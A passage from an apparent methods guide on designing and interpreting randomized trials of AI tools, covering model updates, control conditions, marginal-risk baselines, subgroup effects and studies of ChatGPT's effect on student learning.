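The Turkish trial does well on many of these. Bastani and colleagues published examples of both sets of instructions, limited students to one website, and fixed the number and length of the sessions. Developers' studies are often much vaguer. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies' published documents about their models often don't make clear whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

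Researchers often can't write down every part of a system because no single organisation controls them all. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how the model's developer sets basic limits, the company that builds the product adds instructions and filters, and users add preferences and a chat history. Each usually sees only its own part. Even a model that anyone can download and inspect may be used in a product that nobody outside the company can examine.

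The parts of a system also interact. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a workplace mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model writes a reply that fits this classification, so a moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Someone who tested only the language model would miss this and might well conclude that the system was harmless.

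Not every part will matter in every study. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled studies of university students and found no statistically significant difference in effects between AI platforms, between model versions or between shorter and longer interventions. One suggested reason is that the tasks rarely needed anything that ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't already do. This is some evidence that model version mattered less than one might expect in those studies, but the versions may still have differed in effect. Comparing groups of studies can miss a real difference, particularly when the studies also differ in their students, tasks and tests. The Turkish trial used the same model throughout and assigned the instructions at random, and changing the instructions removed most of the loss.

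A researcher with limited time should concentrate on specifying the parts of the intervention most likely to change what users do. In a study of learning, whether the system gives complete answers probably deserves more care than which of two similar models it uses. In a study of misuse, the safeguards may matter most, since a model that refuses to help is a very different intervention from one that complies, even if both have the same name.

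### Several models at once, and models that change

An intervention can deliberately include a mixture of models. A trial might give participants accounts with three AI companies and let them use whichever they like, or a product might pick a model automatically for each request. Either is a good intervention if the researchers specify which models are available and how the choice is made. The result supports a claim about access to that set of models, which may be what a policymaker wants to know if real users also have several models to choose from.

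When participants can choose among several models, a study's result can't be attributed to any one of them. Comparing participants by the model they chose doesn't solve this, because more skilled participants may pick better models and would have done well anyway. To estimate each model's effect separately, researchers have to assign the models at random, which takes more participants for the same precision. With 300 participants, they could put 150 in the control group and 150 in a group with all three models. Giving each model its own group would leave 75 in each of the four groups and widen the margin of error for each comparison with the control group by about 41%.

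Suppliers can also update a model during the study, so that the study tests a mixture of versions. This came up when, in July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 experts they had approached. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials. Six concerned biology or biological risk, and seven looked at worst-case misuse. The studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

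**Intervention fidelity** is whether participants receive the treatment that the study's design describes. Of the nine challenges that Paskov and colleagues drew from the interviews, this is the only one they rate as native to language models, with weak or no precedent in other trials. A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI company can change a model's safety filters, tools or instructions overnight without telling the researchers.

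One expert was designing a cybersecurity study around public models that could run code and install software. The models then began to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. The expert said that researchers who missed such an update during a three-month study would be comparing results from different versions as if they came from the same one.

How much an update undermines a trial depends on who gets it and when. If all participants get it at the same point in their work, the comparison with the control group can still be sound, but it estimates the effect of a changing system over that period. Suppose participants take part at an even rate over three months, and an update after the first month eliminates a benefit of 0.30 SD. The average effect in the trial would be about 0.10 SD, which is not the effect of either version.

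Uneven exposure to model versions is worse. If researchers test novices in the spring and experts in the autumn, and the supplier tightens the filters over the summer, the experts may appear to gain less from AI only because their version was less helpful. Recording which version each participant used would reveal the problem but may not be enough to correct for it. If an update came halfway through a trial of 110 people, split equally between an AI group and a control group, only about 27 or 28 people would have used each version. Even a fairly large difference in results between the versions could be due to chance.

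The experts' preferred solution is a **versioned snapshot**, a copy of the model that the supplier promises not to change during the study. Paskov and colleagues also recommend identifiers for the whole system configuration, because the filters around a fixed model can still change. For models too dangerous to release, a supplier could give researchers access to the snapshot in a secure environment. These measures all need suppliers to cooperate, but only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, so the study is better evidence of what researchers want than of what suppliers would agree to. It also can't show how often unannounced updates have changed a trial's result.

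A study of how people fare with a live product over a year might reasonably let the product change and report the dates of the updates instead of using a snapshot, because ordinary users get the updates too. Researchers who can't get a snapshot can still put a fixed set of questions to the system every day, several times each, much as Bastani and colleagues did to measure GPT Base's error rate. A sudden jump in refusals or wrong answers would show that something had changed, though the researchers might have to ask the supplier what it was.

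## Choosing the comparison and the outcome

A snapshot can keep a chatbot the same throughout a trial, but the size of the chatbot's effect still depends on what the comparison group has instead. Suppose researchers randomly assign students to six groups, let them study one topic for an hour, and then test them without help. One group studies with the chatbot and averages 61 points. Each of the other five groups has a different control condition.

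| Control condition | Average score (invented) | Effect of the chatbot | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50 | +11 | Is the chatbot better than leaving students on their own? |
| Textbook | 54 | +7 | Does it improve on what most classes already have? |
| Internet search | 57 | +4 | Does it add anything to what students can look up? |
| Older AI tool | 60 | +1 | Is it worth upgrading? |
| Human tutor | 66 | −5 | Can it replace a tutor? |

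All five effects are correct, so one newspaper could accurately report that the chatbot raises scores by 11 points and another that it leaves students 5 points behind. In this experiment, a reader can convert one effect into another by subtraction. Students with search score 7 points higher than students with no help, so the chatbot's 11-point advantage over no help becomes a 4-point advantage over search. Subtracting results from separate trials is much riskier because their students and tests usually differ too.

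A chatbot is most likely to look useful when the control group has no help, but that comparison is also the hardest to interpret. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which some students use ChatGPT to look things up while solving problems and others have no resources. If the ChatGPT group learns more, the cause could be ChatGPT itself or just having help. The paper also describes a trial in which students learned an image-processing technique through dialogue with either ChatGPT or a teacher trained to teach that way. Both groups could ask questions, so the trial is better evidence about ChatGPT as a replacement for a teacher.

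People also rarely go from no technology to a chatbot. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that programmers had code-completion tools before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In a trial that compared Copilot with a bare text editor, some of the measured benefit would come from things the older tools already did.

The right control is usually what the people the claim is about would otherwise have. The 5-point loss matters to a family choosing between a tutor and a chatbot, but a school district that could never afford tutors would be wrong to reject the chatbot because of it.

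### When search engines contain AI

Researchers have often used internet search as the no-AI control, but Google now shows an AI-written summary above the results of many searches. A trial that compares a chatbot with ordinary search may therefore be comparing two AI systems. If these summaries raised the search group's average from 57 to 60 in the invented experiment, the chatbot's effect would fall from +4 to +1 even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

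The choice of comparison matters most for claims about misuse. A finding of "no uplift compared with internet search" would be reassuring if it meant that AI gives an attacker no useful help, but not if it meant that search engines now give the same help as the chatbot.

Researchers can block the search engine's AI features to measure what AI adds to older technology, or leave them on to measure what the chatbot adds to what people have today. Either choice is reasonable, but describing the control condition as "internet search" is too vague. Researchers should report which search engine participants used, when they used it and whether it showed AI answers.

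Participants in the control group can also open a chatbot. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Suppose the true effect is 0.30 SD and a fifth of the control group secretly uses a similar chatbot with the same benefit. The control group's average rises by 0.06 SD, so the measured effect is only 0.24 SD. In a misuse trial, this error would make the AI look safer than it is.

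The experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and letting people admit to cheating at the end without a penalty. Some also suggested removing cheaters from the data, but this can introduce a new bias. The people who cheat may be those who found the task hardest, and removing them would leave a stronger control group while the treatment group stayed the same.

### Marginal risk

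**Marginal risk** is the extra risk that an AI system adds compared with a stated baseline. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a baseline from a control condition. The control condition belongs to one study, while a baseline is a reference point for judging the size of effects across studies or over time.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, introduced this way of framing the debate about AI models that anyone can download. Such a model can provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but some of that information is also on Wikipedia, so the fact that the model provides it doesn't show that the model adds risk. They propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

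1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without these models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They conclude that those studies were not enough to show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

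Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk of open models differently for different kinds of misuse. They judged it low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because downloadable models let people with no expertise make images of specific individuals. The claim "open models increase misuse" would leave out this difference. Their judgement about vulnerabilities applies only to the models of early 2024, and it rests on their assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

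Much of the criticism concerns the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous task with 2023 technology, each new model raises that by two percentage points, and a developer's rule allows an increase of up to five points. Every model passes if the developer compares it with the one before. If the developer compares each model with 2023 technology instead, the third fails because the increase has reached six points. After ten models, 30% of novices can complete the task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially.

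Some AI companies have used their competitors' models as a baseline when assessing risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so explicitly or implicitly as of October 2025. The companies reason that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, keeping their own strict safeguards may prevent very little harm.

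Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they doubt this use of it. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax the airline's safety rules because a competitor has had more fatal crashes. An AI company also often can't tell how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to the damage even if the first is already available.

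The online essay *marginal risk is bs* objects to the use of marginal risk on moral grounds. If a laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic every month, another equally careless laboratory doesn't make this acceptable. The essay also estimates that, with three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total.

A reader replied with an example in which the share is much smaller. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making it safe enough. The first developer to build one determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89.3%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds only about 2.9 percentage points.

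The same is true of each developer when compared with the other two. Their three marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, although stopping all three would remove the whole 89.3%. The 2.9-point figure is relevant for a developer that can only control its own actions, but it would badly mislead a regulator with power over all three. The baseline should depend on what the decision-maker can change.

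Even with a clear baseline, percentage increases can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Some risks have no AI-free baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates baseline risk from historical frequencies and past incidents, except for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

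### Whether the technology or the teaching causes learning

Education researchers have argued about comparisons like these for decades. In 1983 Richard Clark reviewed studies of teaching media, such as television and computers, and concluded that media don't affect learning. He described them as "mere vehicles that deliver instruction" (quoted in Laing, 2015, *The Media Debate*). When a study seemed to favour one medium, Clark attributed the difference to the teaching method or content that came with it. He later proposed a "replaceability" test, which challenges critics to find a medium for which no other way of teaching works equally well.

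Kozma (1991) disagreed. In Lawson and colleagues' summary, Kozma argued that media have distinct affordances (things they make possible), which can affect learning when teachers combine them with suitable methods.

In the Turkish trial, the GPT Tutor version of the chatbot gave students hints instead of answers. Researchers could add a group of students who get the same hints on printed cards. If the cards worked equally well, the effect would come from the hints, and the chatbot would be one way of delivering them, as Clark's view suggests. But a card can't respond to a student's own mistake, and a teacher can't do so for every student at once. Someone who agrees with Kozma could call individual feedback on that scale an affordance of the chatbot, while someone who agrees with Clark could say that the feedback is a teaching method and the chatbot only makes it cheaper.

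Clark and Kozma could agree on every result and still disagree about how to describe it. Clark's warning is more useful for wording a claim, because "ChatGPT improves learning" suggests that ChatGPT will also help in classes that use it without feedback. Kozma's point matters more to a school that can't provide individual feedback any other way. Such a school can reasonably test ChatGPT and feedback as a package against its current lessons. Lawson and colleagues accept such trials as long as the conclusion is about the package.

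Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, applied the debate to ChatGPT. They make three demands of any study that claims an effect on learning:

- It must describe exactly what the treatment was.
- It must describe what the control group did.
- Its outcome must be a valid measure of learning.

Weidlich and colleagues checked some of the experiments in *Does ChatGPT enhance learning?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, and found that only a small minority met all three requirements. They conclude that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT, but add that the pooled results could understate or overstate its benefits.

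### How 63 comparisons held up

Lawson and colleagues then examined all 62 experiments in that meta-analysis, which contain 63 comparisons of ChatGPT with a control condition. They checked whether both groups had the same general teaching methods, the same practice with the kind of task on the test, and the same study time. These controls differ from Weidlich and colleagues' demands, which concern how each group is described and which outcome is chosen.

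| Control | Matched or probably matched | Not matched or probably not | Too little information | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods | 11 | 19 | 33 | 0 |
| Practice with the test task | 14 | 6 | 28 | 15 |
| Study time | 21 | 4 | 38 | 0 |

Only six comparisons clearly met all three controls, and 20 clearly failed at least one. The other 37 may have been fair, but the published descriptions don't give enough information to tell. When Lawson and colleagues gave these the benefit of the doubt, the number meeting all three controls rose to 43.

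Much of the problem is therefore missing description, especially of control groups. Twenty comparisons had no real description of what the control group did, while nine had none for the ChatGPT group. Some used only a label such as "traditional instruction", which could mean a lecture, a textbook or an hour with a good teacher.

In 18 of the 19 comparisons where the groups' teaching methods were known to differ, the ChatGPT group had the better methods, such as feedback that the control group didn't get. At least in those 18, the reported benefit probably overstates what ChatGPT adds to equally good teaching.

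These counts depend on judgement. In an early round, pairs of coders agreed only about 60% of the time, so the team revised its categories and dropped the one for whether both groups had covered the same content. Agreement then rose to about 83%, and the team settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Their standard for matching teaching methods was lenient, since any form of feedback in one group counted as a match for any form in the other.

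Lawson and colleagues' standard for study time is more debatable. If ChatGPT lets students learn the same material in half the time, the saved time is a benefit, and a strict requirement for equal time could hide it. They acknowledge this and suggest that researchers interested in efficiency study it directly.

A study can exaggerate learning through the outcome it measures, as well as through better teaching in the ChatGPT group. In seven of the 63 comparisons, students in the ChatGPT group used it during the final test. In one of these, by Moneus and Al-Wasy, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it without any technology. Another 14 comparisons had no direct measure of learning, and often relied on students' own ratings of their learning, confidence or motivation. One gave too little information to classify.

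That leaves 41 comparisons with a direct test of what students could do without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27, the control group did better in two, nine found no significant difference, and three had mixed or inconclusive results. Only two of the 41 clearly met all three controls, and one favoured ChatGPT while the other favoured the control group. Two comparisons are far too few to show whether ChatGPT helps. The 27 positive results show that students often learned more in the ChatGPT group, but they don't show how much of this was due to ChatGPT.

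### Performance with the tool, learning and retention

An experiment can measure at least three outcomes that people casually call "learning":

- **Assisted performance** is how well students do while they have the AI.
- **Unaided performance** is how well they do without it, usually soon afterwards.
- **Retention** is how well they do without it after a delay, such as a month.

Lawson and colleagues compare using ChatGPT in a test to taking an open-book exam. Higher scores are predictable and are weak evidence of what students have learned. A student could get every answer right by copying and still be unable to solve a similar problem an hour later.

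One study can therefore support opposite claims. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, so "the chatbot helped students solve problems" and "the chatbot harmed their learning" both reasonably describe the result.

"Harmed" is also relative to the control group, who practiced with textbooks and did better on the exam than the students with GPT Base. The students with GPT Base may still have known more mathematics at the end of the session than at the start. If the control group had spent the practice time doing nothing, GPT Base could have looked beneficial on the same exam.

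Researchers can't infer retention from a same-day test. A gap of five points might close within a month as the control group forgets what it learned. It might also widen, because recalling information can help people remember it. A chatbot that spares students this effort could therefore appear harmless on a same-day test even if it reduces how much they remember at the end of term.

To find out, researchers have to test the same students again later, preferably with new questions of similar difficulty. They also need to know what both groups did in the meantime. If the control students started using a chatbot after the trial, the later test would no longer compare students who had used one with students who hadn't. And if many students miss the later test, those who remain in the two groups may not be comparable.

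Sometimes the right outcome to measure is performance with AI assistance rather than without it. A translator who will always have ChatGPT at work may care most about the quality of the assisted translation, and Moneus and Al-Wasy's test is a sensible way to measure that. Assisted performance also matters for misuse, because someone trying to make a biological weapon with an AI system could keep using it until the work was done. A trial that took the AI away before the final task would probably underestimate the danger.

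## Measuring how effects differ between people and kinds of use

Even when a trial measures the right outcome, the same chatbot can affect two students' performance on the same exam differently. **Heterogeneous treatment effects** are effects that differ between people, systems, uses or settings. Measuring them takes far more participants than measuring an average effect, and some of the most interesting groups to compare weren't randomly assigned.

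### Conditional effects and the interaction test

The **conditional average treatment effect** is the average effect among people who share some characteristic, such as being new to a subject. In the notation of potential outcomes it is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where X is the characteristic and the vertical bar means "among people with". Researchers can estimate it for novices by comparing novices who got the AI with novices who didn't, and do the same for experts. Random assignment makes each comparison fair if the AI can't have changed X, so it is safest to record X before the trial starts.

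Two such estimates will almost always differ a little by chance. In an **interaction test**, researchers check whether the gap between them is larger than chance would usually produce. The gap is

interaction = (novices with AI − novices without) − (experts with AI − experts without)

A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose an AI tutor raises novices' scores by 0.30 standard deviations (SD) and experts' by 0.15 SD, each with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and an estimate counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The novices' result is significant and the experts' isn't, so a researcher might conclude that the tutor helps only novices. But the gap between the groups is 0.15 SD with a standard error of about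 0.17, so the tutor could easily help both groups equally.

### Why differences need large samples

Suppose a trial has *N* participants, half of them with AI, and that scores have the same standard deviation σ in every group. The squared standard error of a group's mean is σ² divided by the number of people in it, and when researchers subtract one mean from another, the squared errors add up. For the main effect there are two groups of *N*/2:

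SE² = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so SE = 2σ/√N

For the interaction there are four groups of *N*/4, if half the participants are novices:

SE² = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so SE = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap as large as the main effect takes four times as many participants as detecting the main effect itself. Detecting a gap half that size takes sixteen times as many as the main effect does. The table uses the conventional target of an 80% chance of a significant result.

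| What researchers want to detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.30 SD | About 350 |
| A gap of 0.30 SD between two equal groups (such as +0.45 and +0.15) | About 1,400 |
| A gap of 0.15 SD between two equal groups (such as +0.375 and +0.225) | About 5,600 |

Differences in effect between groups are even harder to detect when the groups are unequal in size. If only a tenth of the participants are experts, detecting a difference between experts and others as large as the main effect takes about eleven times the sample needed to detect the main effect, instead of four times with equal groups.

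The trials that Paskov and colleagues heard about had a median of 110 participants. In a trial of that size, the effect has to differ by about 1.1 SD between two equal-sized subgroups for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no difference between subgroups in a typical AI trial is therefore very weak evidence that none exists, and the same caution applies to the null subgroup result in the wet-laboratory trial described later.

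Differences between groups are easier to detect when the effects have opposite signs. In the invented district where half the students gain 0.25 SD from a chatbot and half lose 0.15 SD, the average effect is 0.05 SD, and a trial that assigned students individually would need about 12,500 of them to detect it. Detecting the 0.40 SD gap between the two halves would take about 800. A trial far too small to detect the average effect can still show that the chatbot affects the two halves differently, if the researchers know which halves to compare.

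### Which subgroups to test

Researchers who don't know which groups to compare may try many. If an AI system affects everyone equally and they run twenty independent interaction tests at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If a test falsely shows that left-handed users benefit more, someone can usually think of a reason why they would.

A **pre-specified subgroup** is one that researchers commit to before they see the results, ideally with a reason and a predicted direction. Committing in advance keeps the number of tests small and lets readers count them. Researchers can also use a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.05 divided by the number of tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold at 0.005 for any novel causal claim. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given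 size then requires a sample about 70% larger than a threshold of 0.05 would.

Even a real difference tends to look too big when it is statistically significant in a small trial. With 110 participants, a difference has to reach about 0.75 SD to be significant at the 5% level, so a smaller true difference can be significant only if it is overestimated.

A **causal forest** is a machine-learning method for finding groups that nobody specified in advance. It builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. Each tree divides people step by step, for instance by experience and then by reading ability, using the splits that make the estimated effects differ most between groups. The usual version uses half of each tree's data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance patterns for real differences. Averaging over the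 trees gives an estimated effect for each combination of characteristics. This can reveal that a tutor helps only novices who read well, which separate tests of experience and reading might miss. The method still needs a lot of data and would be of little help with a couple of hundred students. It also can't use a characteristic that nobody measured.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

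Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran a trial of about that size at Middlebury College in Vermont. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open in their browser, and both groups could search the web. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help. They had not been told to expect this follow-up.

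Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test (approximate 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 13.3), where the control group averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher (−0.2 to 8.0), and the control group averaged 50.0%. The lasting gain is less certain because its interval includes zero. Students with access also cheated more often on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain 17% to 22% of the immediate gain. They found no cheating on the later test.

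Both figures are effects of access, because students were free to ignore the AI. Of the 107 who had access, 75 (70%) used the account. If access did nothing for the other 30%, then

effect of access = 0.70 × effect of use + 0.30 × 0

and the effect of use is 7.2 ÷ 0.70, or about 10.3 points. Contractor and Reyes get 10.4 from a regression that also takes students' backgrounds into account. Besides random assignment, this calculation needs three assumptions:

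- Access made no difference to students who didn't use the AI. This could be slightly wrong, since their browsers opened with ChatGPT where the control group's had Google.
- Nobody in the control group used AI. Only about 1% admitted to it, though detection software flagged 6.6% of the group's essay text as AI-generated, which may include false alarms.
- Nobody would use AI only if it were forbidden.

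The 10-point gain applies only to **compliers**, the students who use AI if they are allowed to and don't otherwise. The 32 students who ignored the account had higher average scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, than those who used it, and they might not have gained 10 points too. A college deciding whether to permit AI needs to know the effect of access, while a student who already plans to use it cares more about the effect of use.

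Dividing by take-up is also a good check on surprising results. In the Maryland trial, about 15% of those with access to the assistant opened it. If it affected nobody else, the average drop of 0.29 to 0.37 SD across everyone with access implies a drop of roughly 1.9 to 2.5 SD among those who opened it. A drop that large is hard to believe, which supports Bartanen's doubts about the result.

### Sorting people by how they used AI

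Contractor and Reyes also examined whether the kind of use mattered, by having a research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. About 61% of users had treated it as a tutor ("augmentation"), 9% had got it to do the writing ("automation"), and 27% had done both. The automation group was only about seven students (0.09 × 75), which is too few for a reliable comparison. The table compares each group with the whole control group, in SD.

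| | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | First essay, AI allowed | Second essay, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI as a tutor | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Did both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Had AI write | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Contractor and Reyes conclude that gains last for students who use AI as a tutor and fade for those who have it write for them. The test scores are weak evidence for this. For the seven students who had AI write, the 95% interval for the difference from the control group a week later runs from about −1.0 to +0.5 SD, so they may have learned more or much less. The fall in their essay scores is too large to be chance. But the detector flagged 86% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated, so their scores would have dropped in the second session even if they had forgotten nothing.

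The size of the group also depends on who or what classifies the conversations. When Contractor and Reyes had an LLM sort them into the same categories, it put 18 students in the group that had AI write, instead of seven.

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed with patterns of use in mind. The researchers taught 318 university students either Python programming or game theory in one session of about 100 minutes, and assigned twice as many to the group with GPT access as to the control group. Everyone took the final exam without GPT. The researchers used logs from an assignment earlier in the session to sort the 212 students with access into five patterns of use.

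| Pattern | What the student mainly did | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Ignored the AI | 38 |
| Rote adoption | Took its answers with little thought | 75 |
| Active trial | Attempted the problem before asking | 63 |
| Verification | Checked or questioned its answers | 12 |
| Error correction | Found and fixed its mistakes | 24 |

Students who attempted problems first, checked answers or fixed mistakes did better on the exam, while those who ignored the AI or copied from it did about as well as the control group or worse. These comparisons can't establish that students should copy less and check more, though that may well be good advice.

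### Why the comparison isn't randomized

Access to the chatbot was assigned at random, but students chose how to use it. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on scores. Half the students are keen and would score 70, and the other half are reluctant and would score 50. Of the keen students with access, 80% use the chatbot as a tutor and 20% copy its answers. Of the reluctant students with access, 20% use it as a tutor and 80% copy its answers.

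| Invented example | Average score |
|---|---|
| Control group | 60 |
| Everyone with access | 60 |
| Used the chatbot as a tutor | 66 |
| Copied answers | 54 |

Tutoring appears to raise scores by six points and copying to lower them by six, even though the chatbot had no effect. Including a randomized control group doesn't help, because the control group contains both kinds of student, while the tutored group is mostly keen students.

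Both trials show signs of such selection. In Middlebury, the seven students who had AI write for them answered 43% of the questions correctly before the session, compared with 26% for those who used it as a tutor. In the game theory course, each step up in prior knowledge, from low to medium or medium to high, was associated with a 16-point higher chance of attempting, checking or correcting. Researchers can adjust for prior knowledge, but they rarely have a good measure of how much a student wants to learn. Error correction is an especially awkward category because students have to understand the subject to notice that the AI is wrong. Nobody in the Python course was in this category, since GPT-4o made hardly any mistakes there.

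Yi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, and their title overstates their results. If behaviour explained why better-prepared students scored higher, the link between preparation and scores should mostly disappear among students who used AI in the same way. That link shrank by less than a fifth in game theory and by just under a third in Python.

Their trial can provide randomized evidence on a different question, whether access helps better-prepared students more, because students' preparation preceded random assignment. All four interaction estimates (two measures of preparation in each of two courses) were in that direction, but none was statistically significant. Yi and colleagues note that detecting interactions requires larger samples, and the Python course had only 81 students.

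### Getting a fair comparison of kinds of use

The most direct remedy is to randomize the kind of use. The Turkish maths trial came close by giving some classes a chatbot that gives answers and other classes a chatbot that gives hints. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including that one, in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards a different way of using the same AI tool.

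In four of these studies, steering raised later test scores. The gain was 0.13 to 0.14 SD when Kreijkes and colleagues required note-taking, 0.18 SD for the hints in Turkey, 0.22 SD when Gallegos gave students written guidance, and 0.78 SD when Hou and colleagues gave them a structured sequence of prompts. The largest gain came from a study with only 95 students. Bassner and colleagues found that a tutor built to guide students taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. Franco and colleagues got students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but exam scores didn't rise. These results are mixed, but they are much better evidence about how to use AI than we could get by sorting conversation logs.

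Researchers often can't dictate how people use a chatbot, but they can run an **encouragement design**, in which they randomly choose who gets advice or a reward for using it in a certain way. The analysis is the same as for access and use. Suppose advice raises the share of students who use AI as a tutor from 40% to 60%, and raises average scores by 0.05 SD. If the advice affects scores only by changing how students use AI, and discourages nobody from using it as a tutor, the effect among the students it persuaded is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25 SD. To be equally precise, a trial in which only a fifth of people change their behaviour needs about 25 times as many participants as one in which everybody does.

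**Principal stratification** means grouping people by how they *would* use AI if they had access. Each person has this trait before assignment, so researchers can fairly compare would-be copiers who have access with those who don't. In the invented example, the would-be copiers in the control group also average 54, so the apparent harm disappears. But researchers can't observe how the control group would have used the AI. They have to predict it from other characteristics or make assumptions, and the result is only as reliable as those predictions or assumptions.

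Researchers can get around this by giving everyone the chatbot for a practice session, recording how they use it, and only then assigning access at random. How people use it in the practice session defines ordinary subgroups, which researchers can pre-specify and test for an interaction. Such a trial shows whether access harms people who tend to copy, but not whether they would do better if they stopped copying, since people who copy may differ in other ways.

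### Differences by task and experience

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, got the opposite result from Contractor and Reyes. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 SD) on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI.

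Both trials used GPT-4o, allowed up to 35 minutes, and tested people without AI straight afterwards, but the tasks differed. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the gap between the groups was widest on questions about debugging. The instructions also differed. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer. People in a hurry have more reason to let the AI do the work. To find out whether the task or the hurry matters more, researchers would have to vary them separately in one experiment.

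The group without AI did better on average at each level of programming experience (one to three years, four to six, and seven or more). But the least experienced band had only four people, so the trial can't show whether AI hurts beginners' performance more.

Shen and Tamkin also describe six patterns of use, with average quiz scores from 24% to 86%. The patterns have the same selection problem as those in the student trials, and the 86% is the average of only two people's scores.

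Other studies have also found that the effect depends on experience, but not always in the same direction. Shen and Tamkin note that less experienced workers usually gain most while they have the AI. They cite an exception from Otis and colleagues, who found that business advice from GPT-4 helped Kenyan entrepreneurs who were already doing well but made results worse for those who weren't.

The economist David Autor and colleagues studied whether the benefits of using an AI tool last after people stop using it. According to the newsletter The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), they gave a random selection of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI drafting tool for three months. By the end, the lawyers' work with the tool had improved by 0.38 SD, and juniors had gained most. When working without the tool, lawyers who had used it still did 0.32 SD better than the control group. This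 gain was 0.45 SD among senior lawyers and much less clear among juniors. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise to turn AI help into lasting skill.

The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes separate groups of junior and expert lawyers, so the split was probably planned. If half the lawyers were juniors, the averages imply a gain of about 0.19 SD for them and a difference of 0.26 SD between the effects on the two groups. With 133 people and one score each, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.35 SD. Repeated tasks and a measure of each lawyer's earlier work could reduce the error considerably, but ruling out chance would still require an unusually precise estimate.

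The Signal also reports that the juniors who had used the tool included more good performers and more poor ones. If AI had the same effect on every junior, their scores would all shift by the same amount and the spread would not change. Unless the wider spread is due to chance, the effect differed among juniors, so "junior" is too broad a category to predict who gains.

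## Sampling the systems and settings a claim covers

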